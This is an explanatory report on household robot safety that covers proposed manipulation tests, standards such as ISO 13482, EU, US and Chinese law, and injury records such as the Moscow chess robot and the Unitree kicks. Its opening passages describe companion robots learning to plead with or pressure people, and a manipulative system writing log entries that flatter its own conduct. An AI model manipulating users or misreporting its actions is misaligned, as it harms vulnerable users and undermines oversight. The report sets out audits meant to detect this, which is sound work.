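The first requirement is that no part of the robot's training may reward attention or spending. This has to cover minutes of use, messages, return visits, purchases and the measures staff use to choose between versions. An auditor can read the training code and the records of release decisions, but a harmless-looking reward such as customer ratings can still favour emotional appeals. The auditor should therefore also run the learning system for the equivalent of a year with simulated users programmed to stay longer whenever the robot pleads or hints. The robot would fail the test if its pleading and hinting became more common.

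A laboratory can directly test whether a robot manipulates people into staying when they say goodbye. It would run 3,000 trials with the voices of children and adults, half with a robot memory that records many lonely evenings and half with a blank one. As with talking toys, finding no manipulation in any trial would be good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. A higher rate with the lonely memory would suggest that the robot uses what it has stored about people to manipulate them. The robot may interrupt a departure for a real hazard, but it must name the hazard at once, for example by saying "The stove is on" rather than "Before you go, there's something you should know."

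Selling by the robot needs stricter rules. Before recommending a product, the robot should say that it is advertising and who is paying. It should never advertise to a child or to an adult whose care plan rules it out, and it should never use stored records of a person's mood to decide when to make an offer. Testers can check this by pairing identical robots with cheerful and miserable users and comparing the offers. An adult should confirm each purchase on a separate device, after a delay long enough for the conversation to end. This makes honest purchases slightly slower, but the protection seems worth the delay.

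Finally, the robot should log its attempts to change what someone does. An entry might read, "19:40, reminded Maria about her tablet, gave the doctor's reason, she refused, told her nurse. Instruction from: care plan." It should also list any stored fact about her mood that influenced the wording. A guardian can read this log without seeing everything Maria confided. Maria should be able to read it too, or choose someone else to read it, because the guardian may have given the robot its instructions. An independent auditor should compare a sample of entries with the robot's recordings, made in test homes with everyone's consent, since a system that has learned to manipulate may also produce entries that make its behaviour look better than it was.

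## Safety standards and product law for household robots

No published safety standard yet requires a maker to run a goodbye test or to try its robot in a kitchen where a toddler-sized dummy has been placed. A maker's obligations before selling a household robot depend on how the law classifies the machine and which technical standard the maker follows. Much of the law that mentions learning is too new for any court to have applied it. The EU's revised liability rules cover products sold after 9 December 2026, and its new machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027.

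### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

Committees of engineers, companies and officials write technical standards, and in general nobody has to follow them. ISO and the IEC, two international bodies, publish most of those for robots and appliances. EU law gives some standards legal weight in five steps:

1. A law sets broad *essential requirements*, for example that a machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use.
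2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write or revise a standard that explains how to meet them.
3. The committee adds an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements.
4. A consultant assesses whether the clauses really meet those requirements.
5. The Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A product that meets a listed standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it satisfies the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. ELE Times describes the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 going through the last two steps. A maker may ignore a listed standard, but must then prove by its own methods that the product is safe enough. For most machines, the maker also carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements before sale.

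How reliable the presumption of conformity is depends on the clause it rests on. If a clause gives a force limit and a test method, an outsider can repeat the test. But when a clause requires the maker to assess a risk and reduce it, two makers can follow it faithfully and sell robots that behave very differently around a child.

The fourth step delays many standards. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the robotics committee of Ireland's standards body, covers 243 assessments between March 2024 and March 2025. The consultants found 31 standards compliant and 14 conditionally compliant, and rejected the other 198. A robot maker can therefore have to comply with a new law before any listed standard explains how. If a standard is delayed, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

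### Which standard covers which robot

| Robot | Main safety standard | Main hazards it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | IEC 60335-2-2, used with the general appliance standard IEC 60335-1 | Electric shock, overheating, moving parts |
| Talking toy | EN 71 and EN IEC 62115 in Europe, ASTM F963 in the United States | Choking, sharp edges, toxic materials, batteries, noise |
| Housework humanoid | ISO 13482 | Collisions, instability, wrong decisions by the robot |

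The appliance standards suit a robot vacuum reasonably well, since it is light, slow and close to the floor. But the general appliance standard has traditionally not covered children playing with the appliance, and toddlers are likely to sit on a robot vacuum.

Robot standards do not cover talking toys, because ISO's robotics committee excludes toys from its remit. Toy standards cover physical dangers, such as a child swallowing, chewing or throwing the toy. They do not test what the toy says, so Miko 3 could pass them all and still suggest jumping from a window.

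The current standard for a humanoid is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers "mobile servant" robots for users of any age or ability. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. NEO's listed running speed is 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h, so on a literal reading the standard does not cover it, even though it could hardly reach that speed in a hallway. A permanent speed cap of 20 km/h or less would remove this obstacle. The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, cannot be used instead because both of its parts exclude consumer products (ISO, 2025).

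Companion robots are harder to classify. A walking robot dog sold for children's play is a toy, even if it is heavy enough to knock a child over. The same machine sold to help an older person around the house would come under ISO 13482. The draft revision of that standard also covers robots with several uses if any one use falls within its scope, which would make it harder for a maker to pick the most convenient label.

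The IEC is writing another standard, IEC 63682, specifically for household robots. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, an early proposal for it, explains that the standard is meant to address appliances that people used to operate by hand but that are becoming partly autonomous. That version excluded vacuums, lawnmowers and any robot covered by ISO 13482, so it would have applied to something like a cooking arm fixed to a worktop. The draft has since reached a committee vote. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German edition, covers indoor robots and the foreseeable hazards that "all persons" encounter, and objections to it are due by 15 July 2026. If the final version drops the exclusion for ISO 13482 robots, a humanoid could come under two standards with different tests.

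The IEC standard *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) sets out ways to measure how well wheeled robots perform, but it does not deal with safety.

### What the revision of ISO 13482 would change

ISO confirmed the 2014 edition without changes in 2020. It circulated a draft revision for a vote between August and November 2024 and registered the final text for formal approval on 24 July 2025. ISO's project page, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed the revision as awaiting approval in mid-2026. It is unclear whether ISO has approved it since.

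ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) no longer covers robots that carry people, and it adds requirements on cybersecurity and data protection. It still excludes toys, and it now excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety", whereas the 2014 edition also covers pets and property where appropriate. If a robot pulled a glass pitcher off a table, the draft would apply mainly to the risk of someone stepping on the broken glass.

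Three of the draft's clauses deal with hazards that ordinary machine standards rarely mention:

- **Autonomous decisions.** This clause covers design, protective measures, instructions and checks. The 2014 edition handles the subject by telling makers either to make the robot's decisions more reliable or to limit the harm a wrong one can do.
- **Mental stress.** The draft places this alongside physical strain and posture. That is a natural place for a robot that startles people, but not for one that pleads with a child to stay.
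- **Data privacy.** This shares a clause with cybersecurity, including protection against unauthorised access.

Each of the three takes up about a page in a draft of more than 120 pages, and none has a heading for learning after deployment.

The draft is much more precise about how reliable a safety function must be. The maker rates each hazard by the severity of the harm, its probability and the person's chance of avoiding it. These ratings determine a *performance level*, from a to e. At level d, the safety function may have between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. A fleet of 10,000 robots running four hours a day would accumulate 14.6 million hours a year, so at the weaker end of level d it would have about 15 such failures. Not every failure would hurt someone, but a toddler has little chance of avoiding a robot, so an accurate rating for a family home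 should raise the level.

Such ratings can still miss errors in which no part fails, such as software mistaking a crouching child for a cushion.

Some of the figures behind the standard are also unsuited to children. The 2014 edition warned that there was no complete, agreed set of pain and injury limits for impacts. The draft refers to existing standards on body sizes and on how fast people approach machines, and a footnote tells makers to consider whether those figures fit older people and children. NSAI lists a new ISO project on the body's tolerance of physical contact, which could supply better limits if the committee includes data on children.

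### Lee's objection

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves out the hardest part of the problem. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Lee argues that safety depends on how the robot and the person affect each other, and is not a fixed property of the machine.

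A robot that would pass every force test can still make someone lose their balance without touching them. Suppose a robot meets an older man with a walking frame in a narrow hallway. The robot slows down, and he takes this as an invitation to go first. When he moves, the robot stops. He hesitates, then steps sideways to let it pass and loses his balance.

Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions, but objects that neither sets binding pass criteria or test methods for them. Manufacturers cannot avoid the problem by restricting where the robot works, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home.

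The second part of the objection is about who decides. A test of how a robot moves around people has to assume how people move, and Lee asks whose gait should set the baseline. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but the working groups do not systematically include them. If the committee does not specify whose gait to use, engineers will probably base the test on healthy adults like themselves, much as researchers did in the pain experiments behind the factory limits.

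### The case for leaving it to risk assessment

The draft relies heavily on risk assessment because, according to its introduction, the hazards vary with the type of robot, its purpose, and how people install and use it. A fixed test written in 2014 would have been designed for slow wheeled servant robots, and makers of humanoids would still be using it. Revising the standard has taken over a decade, so a badly chosen limit could last just as long. Makers would also be tempted to train their robots for a single test course, as with any benchmark.

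Makers can already use ISO's methods for testing physical hazards, and ISO offers a companion guide for those with little experience of risk assessment. The maker chooses which tests to run and may substitute others. This flexibility helps a careful company with an unusual robot, but it also lets a careless company avoid certain tests, such as those near a wall.

Lee is right that this is too weak for a machine that lives with children, but the committee could fix it by requiring tests of a small set of encounters and leaving the rest to the maker's assessment. The test dummies would have to react to the robot, using recorded movements of toddlers, wheelchair users and people with walking frames, because a dummy that follows a fixed path can't reproduce the hallway accident. The standard would also have to list the groups of people the dummies represent. That would answer Lee's question about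 the baseline openly, and anyone left out could object.

There is little sign of this happening soon. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a planned set of rules common to industrial and service robots, was still a working draft in April 2026. Sárosi found the same imbalance in research, with most of the reviewed papers covering physical safety and far fewer covering standards or social effects.

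### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period. NSAI summarises several provisions for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour:

- The maker's risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after sale, including its tasks and the space it moves in.
- The machine must not act outside that defined task and space.
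- It must record data about safety-related decisions by software. The regulation requires the maker to keep these records for a year, and a log of safety software versions for five years.
- It must communicate suitably with people, including what it is about to do and why.

The regulation also requires makers to account for the psychological stress of working with the machine when they design protection, although this requirement was written more for operators than for young children.

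A *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has approved to check products, must assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. For example, it has to examine a network that keeps learning if that network decides when the robot slows down near a child. If fixed software and a laser scanner control the slowing instead, the policy for carrying tea can keep learning without an outside check. This gives makers a good reason not to use learning systems for safety functions, but it leaves hazards such as a knife on a low table to the maker's judgement.

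The term "self-evolving" also fits some kinds of learning better than others. It plainly covers a robot that retrains its weights at home, and probably covers one whose memory changes its behaviour. Fleet learning, in which the maker changes the model and sends it to the robots, is the kind of change most likely to reach families every week, but the maker could argue that a robot updated this way does not evolve by itself.

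The rule on *substantial modification* leaves this gap open. Anyone who makes such a modification is treated as a new manufacturer and must repeat the conformity assessment. But a change counts only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protective measures. A manufacturer that announces weekly updates in advance has planned them, so even an update that makes the robot less safe around toddlers might not count. Parents who modify their own robot for their own use do not become manufacturers, which is fair because they can hardly assess what they have taught it.

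A larger uncertainty is whether a household robot counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes electrical household appliances for domestic use, which come under older laws on electrical and radio equipment. A robot vacuum is clearly such an appliance, but a humanoid that loads the dishwasher could be either. The draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the regulation, so its committee evidently expects humanoids to count as machinery. The IEC, however, is developing its standard as part of its appliance series. If a humanoid is an appliance, none of the regulation's provisions on self-evolving behaviour apply to it. The Commission should settle the classification before manufacturers start choosing for themselves.

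The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which fills gaps left by more specific laws, would apply to household robots. Since December 2024 it has required companies to consider a consumer product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when judging whether it is safe, but it does not specify how to do so.

### Feedback loops in the AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these EU laws that directly addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement would apply to the robot that learned to hurry with drinks because families approved the quick runs, if "biased" covers a bias towards speed as well as unfairness to a group of people.

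The duty covers only high-risk systems. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law governing that product requires an outside body to check it. A network that triggers the emergency stop could qualify, but one used only to fold towels probably would not.

A 2026 amendment has delayed these duties and made them apply less directly to robots. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's summary, it narrows the definition of "safety component". High-risk duties for AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

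The amendment also moves machinery to a part of the Act where few provisions apply directly. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law, again in time for 2 August 2028. A single set of rules is easier to follow, but for the first 18 months of the Machinery Regulation, no specific duty on feedback loops will apply to housework robots. After that, any such duty will depend on how much of the original text the Commission carries over.

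### Who pays when a robot learns something dangerous

Under the EU's 1985 liability directive, a maker could defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. For a robot that changes after it is sold, that defence could cover almost anything that goes wrong later. For example, a robot might be safe when a family buys it, but an update two years later could make it carry a mug of tea too fast past a toddler and scald her.

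The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its "ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". Makers can no longer use the old defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of a safety update, and this was within their control. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

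That principle should cover a robot that obeys a four-year-old's standing order to open the gate, because the maker chose to let a child create such a rule. Except in countries that exclude this defence, the maker could still argue that science could not have revealed the defect at the time. That argument would be difficult to make about an update that erased a safeguard, given the many published experiments on catastrophic forgetting.

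Families will also find it easier to prove their case, because a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. A maker that kept no record of which weights and memory the robot was using may find it hard to defend itself.

Liability is limited as a safety rule because it compensates people only after they are hurt. Psychological harm must be medically recognised, so a child who cries for a week over a lost companion robot would normally receive nothing. A small company may also go bankrupt before the case reaches court. Still, the directive is probably the strongest incentive in EU law for makers to test their updates, because it applies whether the robot is classed as machinery, an appliance or a toy.

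### Toys and children's mental health

The EU's 2009 toy directive requires that toys not endanger users' safety or health, and its standards address physical harm. The new Toy Safety Regulation, which entered into force on 1 January 2026, extends this requirement to children's mental health and development. This could cover a toy bear that explains sexual practices, or a robot that makes a child feel guilty for going to play with friends. The regulation does not apply until 1 August 2030, and toys sold before then will still come under the 2009 directive.

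There is no agreed test for this duty. A toy maker can generally assess its own product if listed standards cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it needs an outside examination. Until there is a standard for mental health, talking toys may therefore need an outside examination, which could make their AI high-risk under the AI Act, whose list of product laws includes toys. That would be good for children, though it would result more from the missing standard than from anyone's plan. A standard based on failures per thousand conversations could eventually replace the outside examination, but a vague standard that only requires makers to consider children's wellbeing would let them approve their own toys again.

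EU toy law makes it harder to evade the rules with an age label. Whether a product is a toy depends on what a parent could reasonably assume from its features, so a plush bunny marked "16 and over" would probably still count as one.

### Updates and security

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses the problem of robots whose makers stop supporting them. From December 2027, makers of connected products must fix security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. The Act does not require makers to keep updating the software that controls a robot's balance or its decisions around children.

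Since August 2025, EU rules on radio equipment have also required internet-connected products, including toys, to protect personal data and privacy. These rules would apply to robot vacuums, talking toys and humanoid robots.

### The United States

Companies can sell most consumer products in the United States without prior approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can set mandatory standards, but the law requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would reduce the risk enough and most companies are likely to follow it. UL 3300, a voluntary safety standard for service and entertainment robots, covers robots used in homes. There is no mandatory federal safety standard specific to humanoid robots.

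Products designed mainly for children of 12 or under are an exception. An approved laboratory must test them, and toys must meet ASTM F963. As in Europe, the rules concern choking, chemicals and noise more than conversation. The United States therefore requires an outside physical test before sale for a $99 plush toy but not for a 30 kg humanoid that walks around the same child. If the humanoid proves dangerous once it is in people's homes, the CPSC can seek a recall.

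Most electronic products need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they can be sold in the United States. This authorisation normally concerns radio interference, but on 28 July 2026 the FCC stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots. According to FCC (2026), national security agencies warned that attackers could use these robots for surveillance or take control of them remotely. Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale, owners can keep using their robots, and makers can apply for an exemption.

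Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* notes that the ban's definition includes the ability to move around and avoid obstacles, which describes many robot vacuums. Nemko, a testing company, advises makers to check a separate list of exclusions too, so a robot that fits the definition may not be affected.

Remote hijacking is a danger, as happened to the family with the shouting Ecovacs vacuum. But the ban depends on where a company builds its robot, regardless of how well the robot resists attack or behaves near a toddler, so a new model from a US factory could have the same flaw and still go on sale. Chinese makers such as UBTech will find it harder to sell new models to American families, who will have fewer robots to choose from and no better evidence that the remaining ones are safe.

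### China

China has both compulsory and recommended national standards. Electric toys must meet compulsory standards and be certified before sale. China is still developing its standards for humanoid robots. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body). Its six parts cover common terms, computing, limbs, whole machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

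The system is a plan for standards that committees will write, so a company cannot yet test a robot against it as a whole. Its advantage is that one committee oversees all the parts, whereas ISO and the IEC have to agree which of them covers a cooking arm or a robot dog. Because the plan includes ethics from the start, committees are also less likely to reduce emotional dependence to a short clause in a collision standard. China's binding rules on companions already cover emotional dependence, so a Chinese companion humanoid faces firmer limits on its conversation than on the force of its contact with a child.

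### Hazards and rules

The table combines the European, American and Chinese rules. "Binds" includes laws that have passed but do not apply yet, with their starting dates.

| Hazard | Binds | Advises | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting, trapping or falling on a child | EU machinery or electrical law; EU General Product Safety Regulation | ISO 13482; UL 3300 | Force limits for children; a standard for legged robots in homes |
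| Hot drinks, knives and medicines | EU General Product Safety Regulation | ISO 13482 on autonomous decisions | A compulsory household test with failure rates |
| Behaviour that changes through learning or updates | EU Machinery Regulation (January 2027), if the robot is machinery; AI Act duties (August 2028) for some systems | ISO 13482 through risk assessment | A duty to repeat safety tests after each material update |
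| Injury caused by something the robot learned | EU Product Liability Directive (after 9 December 2026) | None | A pre-sale check on what it could learn |
| Recording private life | Data protection and children's privacy laws; EU radio equipment rules | ISO 13482 draft on data privacy | Clear protection for guests in many US states |
| Unsafe conversation with children | EU Toy Safety Regulation (August 2030); state bans in California and New York (2027) | Model suppliers' usage policies | A standard conversation test |
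| Manipulation and dependence | EU bans on harmful manipulation; China's companion rules | ISO 13482 draft on mental stress; Chinese industry initiative | A US federal rule for companion robots; a test of what the robot learns to say |
| Loss of support | EU Cyber Resilience Act (December 2027), for security flaws | None | A minimum support period for physical safety |

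## What injury and incident records show

Good injury records would show regulators which gaps in the rules to fill first, but records for household robots are sparse. The best-documented cases of robots hurting children happened in public places.

### How a harm becomes a record

Suppose a humanoid closes its hand on a four-year-old's finger while putting away cups. If the child pulls free unhurt, probably nobody records the near miss. If the finger bruises, the parents may put ice on it, or complain to the maker, which keeps the complaint in its own files. If the finger breaks, the family goes to hospital, where a doctor records only what the parents mention about the cause. The public learns of the incident only if the parents file a public complaint, a journalist hears of it or the maker recalls the robot.

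| Record | What it counts | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Company's report to the CPSC, the US consumer safety agency | Suspected defects and serious risks, with or without an injury | The product, and its software version if the company adds it |
| Complaint in the CPSC's public database | Harm or danger that a consumer or other outsider describes | Whatever the writer knows, usually brand and model |
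| NEISS, the CPSC's hospital sample | Emergency visits that involve a consumer product | The type of product |
| Recall notice | Products that a company must repair, replace or refund | Model and often serial number |
| Safety Gate, the EU's alert system | Dangerous products that national authorities have acted against | Brand, model and hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Harms involving AI, largely from press reports | Whatever reporters found out |

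None of these has a standard place to record what a robot has learned since it was sold. The counts also measure different things. One Safety Gate alert may concern a product that hurt nobody or one that hurt dozens. According to its *Businesses* page, archived in 2013, the CPSC does not guarantee that the complaints in its public database are accurate or complete.

NEISS comes closest to a real injury count. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* explains that hospitals in the sample code the diagnosis, body part, place and products involved. But an unofficial older copy of the product codes on GitHub has a single code for all vacuum cleaners. Under that list, a toddler whose hair caught in a robot vacuum would get the same product code as an adult who tripped over an upright one, and only the written description of the case could show that a robot was involved.

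The sample is also small, covering roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments and no hospitals in 14 states (CPSC, 2026). If robots sent 100 children a year to emergency departments, spread evenly across 5,000 hospitals, the sample would include 1.4 of them on average and would have a 24% chance of including none. With 20 such visits a year, the chance of including none would be 75%.

The CPSC expects a replacement, NEISS-R, to be fully working by the start of 2027. It will take electronic records from hospitals in all 50 states, which should reveal rare hazards sooner. A hospital still can't record a robot's software version unless someone provides it when bringing in the child.

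### What recalls of pool robots show

Pool robots, which do much the same job as robot vacuums but under water, have been the subject of several recalls. The table draws on three CPSC recall notices: *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled*, *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) and *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026). The incident counts for the two Aiper models come from WSB-TV and RecallCheck's *Aiper Seagull Pro ZT6001 cordless robotic pool cleaners*.

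| Robot and year of recall | US units | Cause | Reports | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiper Elite Pro, 2023 | 22,000 | Battery short-circuits if the owner charges it without the adapter | 17 | One minor fingertip burn |
| Aiper Seagull Pro, 2025 | 32,660 | Adapter overheats | 19 | Property damage in five cases |
| Wybot S1 and Osprey 700 Max, 2026 | 5,000 | Battery overheats | 10 | Property damage in nine cases |

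In total, there were 46 reports and one small burn from about 60,000 robots. Every fault was electrical, and none involved how the robot moved or what it had learned. The Elite Pro recall is a good example of how to treat foreseeable misuse, because Aiper replaced the robots even though the danger arose when owners plugged the cord in incorrectly.

These three recalls are examples, not a full count for household robots. A lawnmower has blades and a toy may have small parts, so their injuries will have other causes. US law requires a company to report any case in which a child chokes on a small part of a toy and dies, is seriously hurt, stops breathing or needs medical treatment. The law has no specific reporting requirement for what a toy says to a child.

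Recalls can also be slow. The Wybot robots were recalled three years after they went on sale in April 2023. The recall notice identifies the affected robots by serial number, which works for a battery problem because robots from the same batch contain the same kind of battery. If a weekly update made robots unsafe around toddlers, the dangerous robots would be the ones that had installed it, whatever their serial numbers. A problem caused by one family's stored preferences would be hard to describe in a recall notice.

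### The chess robot

At the Moscow Chess Open in July 2022, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger. The Washington Times (2022) describes a video in which the arm was removing a piece when the boy quickly moved one of his own onto the same square. The arm reached for the new piece and caught his finger, and adults took about 15 seconds to free him. He returned the next day to finish the tournament with the finger in a cast, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022).

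The organisers had rented the robot. Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that its operators had apparently overlooked some flaws, but also that the boy had not given the arm time to respond (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). A seven-year-old moving too soon is a highly foreseeable form of misuse.

The arm was playing chess autonomously, and nothing in the reports suggests that it had learned from earlier games. A low limit on gripping force, or an automatic release when the gripper touched something other than a chess piece, might have prevented the fracture.

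### The Unitree kicks

On 12 November 2025 a kindergarten class visited the science museum in the Chinese city of Xiangyang to watch a humanoid robot perform. The robot took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit a five-year-old girl on the upper lip while she was standing still, according to her mother, who watched the museum's security footage and spoke to 紫牛新闻 (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). The girl lost two milk teeth from the blow and two more during treatment, and needed three stitches. By August 2026 she had received five laser treatments for the scar.

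An employee of 安达创展, the company that ran the show, was operating the robot. The museum said he had misjudged the safe distance and operated it wrongly. The company confirmed that Unitree had made the robot, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). Local officials later described the event as a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened, but that does little to explain why a class of small children was standing around the robot. The mother says there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to watch the children.

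On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot, probably a Unitree G1, kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden. The incident spread across social media. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

Accounts differ on who controlled the robot when it kicked the child. The parents said staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), published by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* describes a pre-scripted routine. Both accounts could be right, because an operator can start a stored routine by remote control, and the robot will then kick anyone in the way.

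Two other cases from 2026 followed the same pattern. In February, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over and bruised an older person. In March, a humanoid dancing in a Shaanxi mall hit a child in the face with its arm, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

Nobody has produced evidence that learning after deployment contributed to any of these injuries. Engineers may have trained the kicks in simulation before sale, but the known causes are that the robots made large, fast movements close to people, apparently without checking that the space was clear, and that in at least three of the four cases no physical barrier kept the audience back. Homes don't have such barriers. The manager of one Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that a complete beginner can easily learn to work these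 robots by remote control, so a ten-year-old could probably do it too.

### What the incident databases add

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the entry on the Urumqi kick, draws on five press reports. It names the alleged developer, the park and the kind of people harmed. It notes that the identification of the model is only likely and that nobody has established the exact cause. That caution is a strength, but the entry omits the software version and the operator's name.

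The number of press reports in an entry mostly reflects how much attention the incident received. The same database has 27 reports on one incident in 2016, when a security robot rolled over a child in a mall. The database also treats incidents that share the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first one reported, so the number of entries is not a count of injuries.

Software writes the summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, which makes them less reliable. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the Xiangyang injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed the robot's operator. The monitor also dates the case to August 2026, when the press covered it, rather than November 2025, when it happened. A count of children hurt by autonomous robots in 2026 could therefore wrongly include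 it. The Shaanxi summary, which gives an "AI malfunction" as the cause, calls for the same caution.

### Why few reports do not show low risk

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a humanoid injuring a child at home, but so few families have humanoids that this is very weak evidence of safety. If 50 homes each used one for four hours a day over 90 days, the total would be 18,000 hours. By the 3/T rule, zero injuries would be compatible with a rate of up to one every 6,000 hours. If those homes had no young children, as 1X initially required of its early adopters, the record would contain no evidence about young children.

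With public shows, the problem is that the injuries are known and the hours are not. Press reports describe three children hurt by performing humanoids in China between November 2025 and August 2026, a period of about 300 days. The rate depends on how much the robots performed:

| Assumed use | Total hours | Rate from three injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots, one hour a day | 300,000 | One per 100,000 hours |
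| 10,000 robots, two hours a day | 6 million | One per 2 million hours |

If the press heard of only one injury in ten, the first rate becomes one per 10,000 hours, which is 200 times the second. Both figures are consistent with the same three news stories. Chance widens the range further, since three observed injuries could easily come from a true average of one or of eight. Injuries at a kick-boxing display in a crowd are also a poor guide to the risk from a robot folding towels, so neither figure predicts injury rates in homes.

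Injury trends are as hard to interpret as injury rates. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to 10 billion in 2026. If hours of use also rose tenfold while injuries tripled, injuries per hour would fall by 70%.

The chess robot shows the risk of relying on a clean safety record. It had appeared at many earlier events without incident, according to AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022). Nobody reported how often a child's hand had been near the gripper at those events, or how often the gripper had nearly closed on one. In a home, a safety filter stopping the robot 30 times a month beside a toddler would be a clear warning sign to the family, but none of the public records would include those stops.

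Psychological harm is even easier to miss. The Xiangyang girl's mother said the scar had also affected her daughter emotionally, but the OECD entry lists only physical harm. A child who becomes afraid to enter the kitchen will rarely appear in an emergency department's records. Journalists, researchers and consumer groups exposed the data leaks and toy conversations that alarmed parents, which would not have appeared in injury statistics.

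### What companies must report

US manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that a product has a potentially dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. CPSC tells companies that they must report even if no one has been hurt. The duty also applies if the company cannot identify a defect or root cause, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026).

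Suppose a maker's logs show that since Monday's update its learning robots no longer wait for toddlers to move away. The maker could not delay its report until its engineers found out why the network changed, which may take months. With weekly updates, it could replace the faulty model twice during the ten-working-day investigation, so it should save a copy on the first day.

The reporting duty is weaker on detail. An older summary from PPAI, a trade association, says a report should include the product, the company, the suspected defect and the nature of the injury, but it does not list the software version. The CPSC has to keep most reports confidential unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement, publishes a safety finding or has the manufacturer's consent. Confidentiality protects companies from unfair early publicity, since many reports turn out to need no action, but it also prevents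 makers from learning from each other's near misses and parents from looking them up before buying. The agency could publish summaries without company names, at least for hazards that several makers share.

In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities without undue delay of accidents in which a product killed someone or seriously affected their health. The American duty is broader because it also covers near misses, although EU companies must also report products they consider dangerous. In China, 中国新闻周刊 reports that experts want accident reporting, safety assessments and operator training standards for robots in malls, schools and tourist sites.

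### What a useful record would hold

Ian Stewart, a US product-liability lawyer writing for CLM, expects an injury case to depend on the robot's decision logs, its sensor data from the time of the injury and the exact version of the AI model. The family in Xiangyang asked for the running log, the operator's training records and the investigation report, but had received none of them nine months after the kick. They settled soon afterwards on undisclosed terms, 羊城晚报 reported on 29 August 2026, and the museum's robot shows continued.

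A useful report on a scald at home might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 41, safety filter 12, copy of the memory at 17:00 | Whether a laboratory can reproduce the behaviour |
| Recent changes | Model 41 installed on Monday; a parent removed the playroom restriction on Sunday | Whether an update or something learned at home came first |
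| Operating mode | Policy in control, filter on, no remote operator | Whether a person or the software chose the movement |
| People present | A toddler 80 cm away, one adult in the next room | Who was at risk and who could have stepped in |
| Sensor log | The 30 seconds before contact and 10 after, with proposed and actual movements | Whether the robot detected the child, and when |
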